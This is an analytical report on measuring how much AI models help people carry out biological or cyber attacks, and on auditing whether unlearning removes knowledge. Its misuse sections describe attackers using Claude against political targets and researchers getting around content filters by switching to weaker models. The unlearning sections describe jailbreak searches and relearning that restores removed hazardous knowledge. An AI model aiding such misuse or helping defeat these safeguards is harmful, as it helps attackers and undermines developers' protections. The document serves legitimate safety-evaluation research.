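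The trial also left out some real obstacles, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one continuous project. The 5–7% completion rate therefore doesn't measure the chance that a novice could make a dangerous virus.

### Novices or experts

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study. A trained biologist knows what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and may need help with only one or two steps. In OpenAI's written trial of GPT-4, experts' accuracy rose more than students'. If experts benefit first, a company that waits for novices to succeed will recognize the risk late.

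Novices are worth studying because there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack if they could. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, but a group of 200,000 biologists would have only 0.2 on average. The biologists would need to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed to contribute as much to the expected number of successful attacks. That is possible if novices almost never succeed, and biologists' attacks might also do more damage. Which group matters more therefore depends on novices' success rate, which the trial tried to measure.

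Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more or less from the models (P = 0.27), but all of their participants were novices, so we can infer almost nothing about experts from this result. A trial of experts would be harder to run, because a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years in the laboratory differ far more than two beginners do. Researchers could have each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. They could then compare each expert's two results, although experts who used the model first might apply what they learned from it to the second task.

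### Repeating the trial

Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, notes in a post for METR that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes using benchmarks for individual releases and running large trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks are still a good guide. This suits models that a company can withdraw or protect better if a trial finds a problem, but not open-weight models.

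The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. If costs rose in proportion to the number of people, a trial with 320 per group would cost about $8 million. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the true figure might be lower. Righetti considers skilled staff scarcer than money, since four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good safeguards take months to develop.

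Active Site plans to repeat the trial as models improve. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still writing that future studies could find larger gains with newer models.

A repeat of the same size could detect a large change. If newer models raised the completion rate by 15 percentage points, from 6.6% to 21.6%, about 80 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. To detect a smaller gain without recruiting hundreds more people, the researchers could use progress through the steps as their main outcome, as long as they say so before the trial starts.

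## Expert forecasts and records of real misuse

Evaluators can't randomly assign people to attempt a real attack with or without a model. To estimate how much AI adds to the risk of an attack, they can ask experts for forecasts or study people who have already misused a model. Either way, someone has to judge what would have happened without the AI.

### Forecasting an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%.

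Participants then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached some level of ability by early 2026. In one, a model matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.5%, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. The median expert's estimate was five times the earlier one, an increase of 1.2 percentage points. If an epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, that increase adds at least 1,200 expected deaths in that year.

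Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Experts who stood by their answers should then have raised their forecast for 2028 from 0.3% to about 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed a different panel, using a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, the median was again 0.3%. The two panels may have held different views, or matching virologists on a test may have seemed less alarming once a model had done it. In either case, o3's result alone doesn't make 1.5% the best current estimate.

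The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make a living influenza virus, slightly lower than if a model did well on a test. This is odd because making a virus is much closer to an attack than answering questions about one. The gap may be noise, or the experts may have taken a high test score as a sign that AI had also advanced in other ways.

The forecasters thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In the influenza scenario, their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals), frontier models had to keep their weights closed, and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. But people can already download capable open-weight models.

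### What a conditional forecast measures

The 1.5% is a conditional probability, the chance of an epidemic if a model turns out to have the ability. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know instead how much adding that ability would change the risk if everything else stayed the same. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on using prediction markets to make decisions, points out that a 90% chance of A when you observe B implies nothing about the chance of A if you cause B.

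Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of fast AI progress, with a yearly epidemic risk of 1.3%, and an 80% chance of slow progress, with a risk of 0.05%. The overall forecast is 0.3% (0.2 × 1.3% + 0.8 × 0.05%). If a model will match the virologists only when progress is fast, news that one has done so raises the forecast to 1.3%. The forecast more than quadruples even if skill at troubleshooting virology experiments has no effect on the risk. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* compares this problem to confounding in epidemiology, where a common cause makes two things rise together although neither affects the other.

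Survey organisers could get closer to the causal question by asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether a company releases a particular model, and to give an estimate for each result. The toss is unrelated to the pace of progress, so any difference between the two estimates would have to come from the release. The answer would still be a judgement, because forecasters can observe only one of the two outcomes.

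Observers will also learn little from events about which estimate was right. The chance of no such epidemic in 2028 is 99.7% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. Even at 1.5% a year, they would have to wait about 200 years for a 95% chance of seeing one.

### Predicting the laboratory trial

Forecasts of a trial are easier to check. Before the results of the 2025 laboratory trial were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the median predictions, and the ratios come from dividing these medians.

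| Group | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, and their predictions fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, but warn that the groups were small. That ranking is correct for the success rates. But the virologists expected the smallest relative benefit from AI, and their ratio is almost the same as the 1.32 that the trial's researchers estimated for the core tasks after pooling all the data. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate what novices can do with the internet alone. Righetti notes in a post for METR that this baseline had been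 a major point of disagreement, so the control arm was informative even though the trial found no significant uplift.

In 2025, forecasters overestimated by years how long models would take to match virologists on a test, but they also overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory. Correcting the first error by assuming that forecasters always underrate AI would have made the second error worse.

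Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference, so the median hides much more disagreement than the trial could resolve.

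Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the result of a future trial would change their estimates. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did, the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters expect a fivefold increase in laboratory success to roughly double the risk. No trial can measure this link between laboratory success and real harm, so a survey is useful here, as long as readers treat its results as opinion.

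The forecasters' median prediction for a repeat of the trial in 2026 was that 7% of the AI group would succeed. The middle half of the predictions lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. The forecasters had seen one another's earlier forecasts, so some of this agreement may be imitation.

### Speed, scale and depth

Investigators at AI companies can study attacks that people have carried out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. In cybercrime, these are roughly how fast attackers work, how many targets they can handle and how far they get into each one.

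The investigators have no control arm, but they can see a lot of what each person did, including requests to the model, the code the model wrote and sometimes lists of targets. They seem to reconstruct the operation, work out which parts the model did, and then estimate how many people and how much time the same work would have taken without it.

In one case from the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker working alone used Claude to attack European political parties, news media and think tanks. The hacker developed and debugged a new way into websites in one session with Claude. Anthropic counted 42 targets. The hacker got inside at least 14 of them, copied records of donors and members, and built a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement. Anthropic concludes that campaigns like this would previously have required teams of operators.

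That is plausible, but it's hard to turn into an uplift ratio, because Anthropic observed only the 14 break-ins made with AI. The ratio would be 1.4 if the hacker could have managed ten alone, and 14 if the hacker could have managed only one. The hacker also had a custom tool for finding exposed passwords to AI services. This would be a sign of real skill if the hacker wrote it unaided, but not if Claude did.

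Investigators sometimes know more about an attacker's own ability. In another operation, two of the hackers were computing students, and one had been an intern at a security company. A third operation matched public reports about Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group that was active long before chatbots existed. Analysts could compare its campaigns before and after it began using AI, although its targets' defences will also have changed.

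Anthropic also uses two baselines. Its definition refers to a world without AI, but the company also says that some of these campaigns would have needed many skilled people "even just a year ago", when attackers already had capable models. Neither comparison isolates what Claude added, because an attacker without Claude might have used a competitor's model.

The amount of content an operation produces can be a misleading measure of its harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Few real people seem to have engaged with most of them, and Anthropic put the operation in the second-lowest of six categories for how far such content spreads. The agency produced far more articles than a few writers could have, but probably did little more harm.

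### Judging help with biological research

Anthropic is more cautious about biology. It describes five cases in which scientists, or services that resold them access, got around its regional restrictions for research that could have both medical and harmful uses. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu. Anthropic's filters block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones. Anthropic judged the uplift to be "primarily clerical", but the help included proposing and designing studies, which seems more than clerical. Anthropic based its judgement partly on the models' inability to do expert-level research, which it knows about mainly from its own tests. If those tests underestimated the models, Anthropic may have underestimated the uplift too.

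In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the design of the experiments. This is clearly a gain in speed, but like a written trial, it doesn't show whether someone could make the planned experiments work.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It takes the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are determined to use American models for sensitive work, but not that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. The claim about determination is well supported, since people rarely go to such trouble for something useless. But the researchers may value the models mostly for routine tasks, such as editing papers.

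### Who is missing from the records

Anthropic can describe only the misuse it detects, and it says the cases it published aren't typical, so averaging them wouldn't show how much AI helps attackers in general. Suppose 80 amateurs gain a lot from a model and 20 professionals gain little. If Anthropic catches half of the amateurs but only a tenth of the professionals, who are better at hiding, about 95% of the cases it sees (40 of 42) would show a large gain, compared with 80% of all cases. The bias could also run the other way if professionals' larger operations leave more traces. Anthropic's cases also exclude people who attack without AI, the natural comparison group.

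Anthropic is also judging its own product. It might overstate uplift, because dramatic cases make its models look powerful and its investigators alert, or understate it to reassure regulators. It uses the biological cases to argue that its filters work where it designed them to and that only trusted users should get the most sensitive abilities. Both claims may well be true, but Anthropic has an interest in each.

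Outsiders can confirm parts of the record. For instance, Microsoft had already described one method that the Russian group used to steal data from hotel guests. This helps confirm that the attacks happened, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed. To check that, Anthropic could give outside investigators the evidence from a few cases, without its own conclusions, and ask each for a range of estimates.

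### What others publish

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), by contrast, found no evidence that its models had given attackers "novel offensive capabilities". According to WPTV's *Evolution, not revolution*, Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, described the effect as "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities".

Much of the contrast comes from their different baselines. OpenAI asked whether its models let attackers do something that no attacker could do before. Anthropic asks how much more a particular attacker can do, and it agrees that none of its cyber cases depended on an entirely new technique. If an amateur becomes able to do a professional team's work, that is a large change by Anthropic's standard but no change by OpenAI's. Anthropic's cases are also more recent and involve stronger models.

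In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains from AI in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. By May, the group was describing AI use on an "industrial scale". *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026), a Google analyst's summary of the May findings, adds that the group had for the first time caught criminals using an attack it believes AI helped to develop against a previously unknown software flaw.

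Google also draws on Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates computer break-ins for victims. Those investigations start with a break-in, so they can find attackers who used another company's model or none. If Google published how long attackers took to steal data in break-ins with and without signs of AI use, readers could roughly compare the two groups, though attackers who adopt AI may differ from the rest in other ways.

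Any single developer sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use several AI models at different stages, alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covered AI activity, other activity and impact in separate sections. This format is useful because it shows how much of the work people did without AI. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that would also suit this format. Its operators used ChatGPT to help set up a fake research centre, but much of what the centre published seems to have been original work by local employees who didn't know who they were working for.

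Government notices don't always add independent evidence. In February, ThaiCERT's *Google Reports Hackers Using Gemini to Develop Malware and Conduct End-to-End Cyberattacks* (2026) passed on Google's findings to readers in Thailand. The notice is a useful public service, but treating it as confirmation of Google's findings would count the same evidence twice.

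## Unlearning audits that use a retrained model

An auditor can sometimes check an unlearned model against a model retrained without the data that was supposed to be forgotten. If the two models behave alike, the unlearning has worked. No such comparison is possible for a real attack, because nobody can rerun it to see what would have happened without the AI model that the attacker used.

Most researchers in the field accept this standard. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, call it the gold standard: nobody should be able to tell the unlearned model's behaviour from that of a model that never saw the data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, write it as a formula. Give both models the same m test inputs, measure the distance between their predictions on each, and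 average the squares:

d = (1 ÷ m) × Σ ‖prediction of unlearned model − prediction of retrained model‖²

Unlearning succeeds if d is no larger than some small tolerance. The tolerance can't be zero, because even two models trained on identical data differ a little if their training starts from different random numbers.

Unlearning is supposed to avoid the cost of retraining, so researchers try out methods on small models, where they can afford the comparison.

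### Authors who don't exist

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, made the comparison cheap with invented data. They had GPT-4 write about 200 authors who don't exist, with 20 questions and answers for each. No existing model knows these people, so the researchers control everything a model learns about them. (In a first attempt, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and kept putting "shadows" and "tides" into their book titles, which would have made the answers easy to guess. Maini and colleagues then fixed details such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs in advance.)

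The test has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on all 200 authors, which gives the original model.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same language model on only the authors it should keep, which gives the retrained model.
3. Apply an unlearning method to the original model to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors.
4. Ask the unlearned and retrained models about the removed authors, and compare the results.

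Retraining repeats only the fine-tuning, which takes little computing power. This makes the test less realistic, since a commercial model learns about real people mostly in pretraining, its first and much longer stage. TOFU still became popular, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

### The truth ratio and forget quality

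To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues calculate how strongly each one prefers a correct answer to wrong ones:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of the correct answer

Long sentences are less probable than short ones, so each probability is first raised to the power of 1 ÷ (number of tokens). The wrong answers keep the form of the correct one but change the fact. For example, if an invented novelist writes historical fiction, a wrong answer might give her genre as romance. The correct answer is a paraphrase because a model may give an inflated probability to the exact sentence it was trained on.

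Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model assigns the correct answer an adjusted probability of 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The wrong answers average 0.20, so the truth ratio is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The retrained model, whose training data never mentioned the novelist, assigns the correct answer 0.40 and the wrong ones an average of 0.44, for a ratio of 1.1. A low ratio suggests that the model has learned the fact, but the retrained model will also have some low ratios by chance.

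The auditor therefore collects the ratios for every question about the removed authors and compares the two models' whole distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any value r, each model has some share of its ratios at or below r. The test finds the r at which these shares differ most and calls that difference D. With N questions, the formula in the appendix to *TOFU* gives a p-value of

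p = 2 × e^(−N × D²)

up to a maximum of 1. Maini and colleagues call this p-value the *forget quality*. Researchers usually hope for a small p-value, but here a large one is good, because it means the test could not tell the models apart.

The test for removing two authors uses 40 questions. Suppose the two distributions differ most at a ratio of 0.8, and 30 of the unlearned model's ratios and 14 of the retrained model's are at or below that value. Then D is 30/40 − 14/40 = 0.40 and p is 0.003, so the unlearned model fails at the usual 0.05 level. If more unlearning reduces the unlearned model's count from 30 to 22, D falls to 0.20, p rises to 0.40, and the model passes.

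With 40 questions, a model passes whenever D is below about 0.30, so it can still retain much of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. With 400 questions, the limit is just under 0.10, and a D of 0.20 gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. Forget quality is therefore not comparable across forget sets of different sizes, and a pass on the smallest set is weak evidence. To claim that two models are alike, an auditor should instead run an equivalence test on D, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for uplift studies.

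The test works on models with a known training history. When Maini and colleagues compared retrained models with one another on the forgotten authors, the p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. Comparing a retrained model with one trained on all 200 authors gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹.

A broken model can also pass the forget quality test. A model that produces gibberish may assign similarly low probabilities to correct and wrong answers, so its truth ratios can resemble those of a model that never knew the facts. Maini and colleagues therefore also report *model utility*, the harmonic mean of nine scores covering the authors the model should still know about, real authors and general facts. The harmonic mean drops sharply if any one score is close to zero. If eight scores are 0.80 and the ninth is 0.01, the harmonic mean is 0.08, while the ordinary average is 0.71.

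None of the four simple methods tested reached a p-value of 0.05 on the smallest forget set. On the larger sets, the models with high forget quality had become unusable. When asked about one author's career, an unlearned model started a sentence and then repeated the word "running". Five months later, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99, close to the maximum, on the smallest set, which is the easiest to pass.

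### Knowing less than the retrained model

Unlearning can also fail by making a model perform too poorly on the removed data. Suppose a hospital removes a patient's record from a diagnostic model. If the model then fits that record much worse than records it was never trained on, anyone with a copy of the record can work out that it was in the training data, and therefore that the patient probably had the disease.

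Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built a score for this out of membership inference. They take the forgotten texts and similar texts that no version of the model has seen, and measure how surprising the model finds each one. The AUC here is the chance that a random forgotten text surprises the model *more* than a random unseen one, the reverse of the usual scale. An AUC near 0 means the forgotten texts are still familiar, and an AUC near 1 means they have become suspiciously strange. The score is

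privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model

The retrained model's AUC should be about 0.5. Comparing the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained model's accounts for other differences between the two groups of texts, such as their age.

Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and accepted leakage between −5% and 5%. On the news articles, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.47. The table compares that model with three versions of *gradient ascent*, a method that runs training in reverse to make the text to be forgotten less probable. The knowledge scores measure, out of 100, how much each model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

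| Model | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of kept articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with further training on kept articles | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the original model on kept articles | 50.2 | −96.1% | 44.8 |

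An auditor who only asked the models questions would have approved the version that combined gradient ascent with further training on kept articles, because it scored 31.0 on the forgotten articles, close to the retrained model's 33.1. But that version had a leakage of 108%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98, so an attacker could identify the forgotten articles almost perfectly. Gradient ascent alone came closest to zero leakage, but only because it made the model unusable.

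The retrained model scores 33.1 on articles it never read because it can guess, and because wrong answers share words with right ones. A score of zero is therefore further from the retrained model's score than 50.2 is. Lee and colleagues still count zero as a success on their tests of memory, though they treat over-forgetting as a failure on their privacy test. Counting zero as a success makes sense for a publisher who only wants the text never to appear again, but it departs from the standard of matching the retrained model.

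### A better score with the answers intact

The truth ratio depends on which sentence stands in for the correct answer, and Cho and colleagues showed how misleading this can be. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best possible score and lower scores are worse.

Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the TOFU data from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet when they asked the unlearned model what one invented author's parents did, it gave the original answer word for word (a florist and a game developer). The model now resembled the retrained model on the paraphrases, but it still gave a high probability to the sentences it had originally learned. When they used those sentences in the formula instead of the paraphrases, forget quality was −31.05. This is better evidence that forget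 quality was worse than of how much worse, since an exact test on two sets of 40 ratios can't go below about −23.

A p-value of 0.05 is −1.3 on this scale, so −5.03 was still a clear failure by TOFU's test. But a researcher comparing methods by how much they raised forget quality would have wrongly credited this one with a large gain, although the model could still recite the forgotten answers. Auditors can guard against this with little extra work by scoring both the paraphrase and the original sentence and reporting the worse result.

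Cho and colleagues went further and dropped fixed answers altogether. Their measure, FADE, has each model write 100 answers to every question, then checks how probable the other model finds them:

FADE = average of log(p_retrained ÷ p_unlearned) over the retrained model's answers + average of log(p_unlearned ÷ p_retrained) over the unlearned model's answers

A score of zero means the two models are the same. Random differences in training push the score above zero, so Cho and colleagues also compared retrained models with one another to find the lowest score to expect. None of the five unlearning methods they tested came close to that score, and two moved the model further from the retrained one the longer they ran.

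In one example, a retrained model guessed when asked about the profession of an author's father. It gave "a professional videographer" a probability of about 30%, and two other models retrained from different random starts gave that answer about 6% and 0.2%. All five unlearned models gave it a probability below one in a million. Some of them repeated a single word, and one often replied that its understanding didn't cover the subject.

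Saying "I don't know" is more honest than guessing, so a developer may not want an unlearned model to match a retrained model that guesses. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) notes that a perfect match may mean inventing facts about people, while a standard "I don't know" may reveal that someone asked for the data to be removed. The conflict mostly disappears if the developer trains both models to admit ignorance about anyone obscure, because the retrained model then also says it doesn't know and the reply no longer reveals a removal request.

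Researchers have also begun to test the metrics themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) checks 12 of them on models whose knowledge the researchers control. A good metric should separate models that have the knowledge from models that don't, and its result should stay the same after a harmless change, such as storing the model's parameters at lower precision. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, ran similar checks on 13 metrics for models that handle images and text. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was the best at separating models with and without the knowledge, but it did less well when the models were altered afterwards. This fits the TOFU results. The test distinguishes models with different training data well, but is less reliable on a model that an unlearning method has made behave unusually.

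### When the order of training matters

The retrained-model standard assumes that a model's behaviour depends on which data it saw and not on the order. But developers train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on following instructions, then on refusing unsafe requests. Yu and colleagues argue that training in stages can prevent *local* methods, which adjust a model using only the forget set, from meeting the standard. Local methods are attractive because the developer doesn't have to use the rest of its data again.

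Two models trained on the same data in opposite orders end up slightly different. Suppose the same local method is then applied to both. For simple linear models and gradient ascent, Yu and colleagues prove that each step multiplies the part of the difference that involves the forget set. If that part grows by 10% a step, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Two models that were both close to the retrained model would also be close to each other. These two are far apart, so unlearning has failed for at least one of them, and a method that doesn't use the training order can't correct for it.

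The standard would still fail eventually if, as an auditor might propose, each model were compared with its own retrained copy, trained in the same order. The two retrained copies stay fixed while the unlearned models keep moving apart, so at least one unlearned model ends up far from its own copy. A better objection is that developers stop long before then, since too much gradient ascent ruins a model.

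Yu and colleagues therefore looked for the effect early on, in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets, varying only when it learned to refuse unsafe requests, and then had it unlearn the refusals. After a single pass of gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the model had learned refusals first and by 2.9 if it had learned them last. In some models, the order also changed the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores by more than 20 points.

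These experiments show that the same method gives different results on models with different histories, but they don't measure how far any model was from a retrained one. The proof also doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, which include most of the stronger ones. Still, a local method that passed on one model may fail on another that learned the same data in a different order, so each model needs its own audit.

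### Questions that need both kinds of knowledge

Benchmarks usually test forgotten and retained material separately, but users' questions can involve both. For example, someone might ask a model that has unlearned biological weapons whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine made from a toxin that could also be used as a weapon, so it isn't obvious whether the question belongs with the forgotten or the retained material.

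Hu and colleagues made a simple version of this problem by joining two questions. One asks what Harry Potter sees in a magic mirror, which the model should have forgotten, and the other asks for the name of a kingdom in a different series of novels. A retrained model might guess at the first but should still answer the second. After gradient ascent, the overlap between the model's answer to the retained question and the original model's answer was 0.31 when the question was asked alone, and 0.14 when it was joined to a Harry Potter question. On a set of questions about famous people, the overlap fell from 0.25 to 0.09.

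Hu and colleagues report no score for the original model on the joined questions, so some of the drop may come from asking two questions at once. Word overlap is also a crude measure, as they acknowledge. But in a sample they print, the original model answers both halves of a joined question, while the unlearned model's output breaks down into meaningless symbols.

Another test put terms from the forgotten material among the wrong options in unrelated multiple-choice questions, such as a biological term in an algebra question. This had little effect on accuracy for most unlearning methods, but with RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representation of the forgotten subject, accuracy fell from 61% to 50%. A model that had never been trained on the subject would have no reason to do worse when the term appeared, so the drop also reveals what the developer removed.

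### Asking the same thing many ways

A model may fail to answer a question in its original wording but answer a rephrased version correctly. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, therefore use a *worst-case score*. They rephrase each question up to 15 times, and ask each version again after showing the model three unrelated questions with their answers. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model gets every version wrong.

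They also replaced word overlap with a language model that judges whether an answer is correct. "Her father was a florist" and "Her father was a dentist" share four words out of five, so word overlap could make a model that has forgotten the father's job seem to remember it.

On 100 questions about little-known historical events, worst-case scoring put the share of facts that unlearned models still knew up to 43 percentage points higher than asking each question once did. On questions about famous people, the difference was 6 to 28 points, depending on the method. Tests that ask each question once can therefore badly overstate how much a model has forgotten.

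Worst-case scoring has its own bias, because more attempts mean more lucky guesses. A model with an independent 5% chance of guessing right on each of ten versions gets at least one right 40% of the time. Singh and colleagues limited this bias by asking for specific names, dates and places. But many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers, and a model that knew nothing could easily get one version of each right. An audit can correct for this by giving the retrained model the same rephrased questions and subtracting its worst-case score. Singh and colleagues had no retrained model, because the facts they tested came from pretraining.

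### Where current methods stand

In *Learning What to Forget* (June 2026), Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion compared methods under this kind of worst-case scoring. They removed information about 20 invented authors from a Llama model and about ten real people from a smaller Phi model. Their method, ATWU, learns which words in a text carry the information to be forgotten and leaves ordinary grammar alone. JensUn, by Singh and colleagues, trains a model to reply "No idea". Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. The figures are percentage falls from the original model's scores.

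| Method | Invented authors: forgotten | Invented authors: retained knowledge lost | Real people: forgotten | Real people: retained knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 81.4 | 22.7 |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 85.4 | 36.1 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient difference | 39.7 | 17.3 | 81.9 | 36.7 |

The best methods now remove nearly all the measured knowledge of invented authors with little loss of other knowledge. Knowledge of real people is harder to remove, and even with ATWU the model lost more than a fifth of what it should have kept. This is probably because what a model knows about real people is connected to everything else it learned in pretraining, but the two halves of the table use different models, which makes them hard to compare.

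Rankings also depend on how much effort goes into tuning each method. Yüce and colleagues found that RMU, a method from 2024, beat several newer ones once they had tuned it properly. Singh and colleagues, who invented JensUn, reported that a judge preferred its general answers to the original model's 48% of the time, but Yüce and colleagues got 11% when they tested it on the invented authors. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of ten methods for images and text, gradient difference, one of the oldest, tied for first place.

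None of the figures in the table involves a retrained model. They show that a model gives far fewer correct answers than before, which may be enough for a company that only wants to stop it from repeating someone's personal details. They don't show that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data, and a model that replies "No idea" to every question about one author doesn't behave that way. Researchers could easily check ATWU and RMU against the retrained-model standard, because producing the retrained model for TOFU takes only one more round of fine-tuning.

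## Unlearning audits where no retrained model exists

Retraining is much harder outside tests like TOFU. If a model learned something in pretraining, the developer would have to repeat the pretraining, which Singh and colleagues call infeasible in practice. Outside auditors usually don't know what the pretraining data were, so *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) limits its method to data added in fine-tuning.

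With hazardous knowledge, it's also unclear which training data to leave out. A patient's file is a definite piece of that data, but facts about pathogens are spread across textbooks, papers, news stories and forums. A model can learn from just a few fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages, as Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

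Auditors without a retrained model use other baselines. Random guessing gives the score expected with no knowledge of the subject. Comparison with the original model shows how far the score has fallen, but not whether the drop is the right size. A smaller model has less knowledge of the hazardous subject, but also of everything else. The closest substitute for a retrained model is one trained on data from which the developer has removed whatever looks hazardous.

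### A score close to guessing

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) popularised random guessing as the baseline. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They cover knowledge close to dangerous knowledge but leave out sensitive details. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

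Li and colleagues applied an early version of RMU to a model with 7 billion parameters. Its biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, while its score on a general test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest,

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

By this formula, the share of biology answers the model knew fell from 54% to 6%.

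Two other results suggested that the knowledge was gone. Probes trained on the model's internal activations did only slightly better than chance. On a larger model, an automated search for prompts that bypass safeguards extracted answers in fewer than 50 steps before unlearning, but yielded only gibberish after 2,500 steps on the unlearned model. However, simple probes can miss knowledge, and the search was tested on only two questions.

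A score near the 25% baseline shows that a model has stopped giving the right answers, but a model that had never read the hazardous texts would probably score higher. Such a model would still know ordinary biology, which helps to rule out wrong answers. The unlearned model had lost some of that knowledge too, since its score on basic virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. Even someone who knew no biology could easily beat the unlearned model, because O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions.

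O'Brien and colleagues reduced the problem by dropping every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. In a second version of the test, they scored the probability of each answer separately, so the model never saw the options together.

### Knowledge that came back

The more serious problem is that the knowledge often returns with a little more training. Testers check for this by training the unlearned model briefly, typically on related text or some of the forgotten material, and then repeating the questions. Li and colleagues tested their own method this way and found that the cybersecurity score was restored. They had designed the method for models that stay on a company's servers, and wrote that it doesn't prevent relearning in open-weight models.

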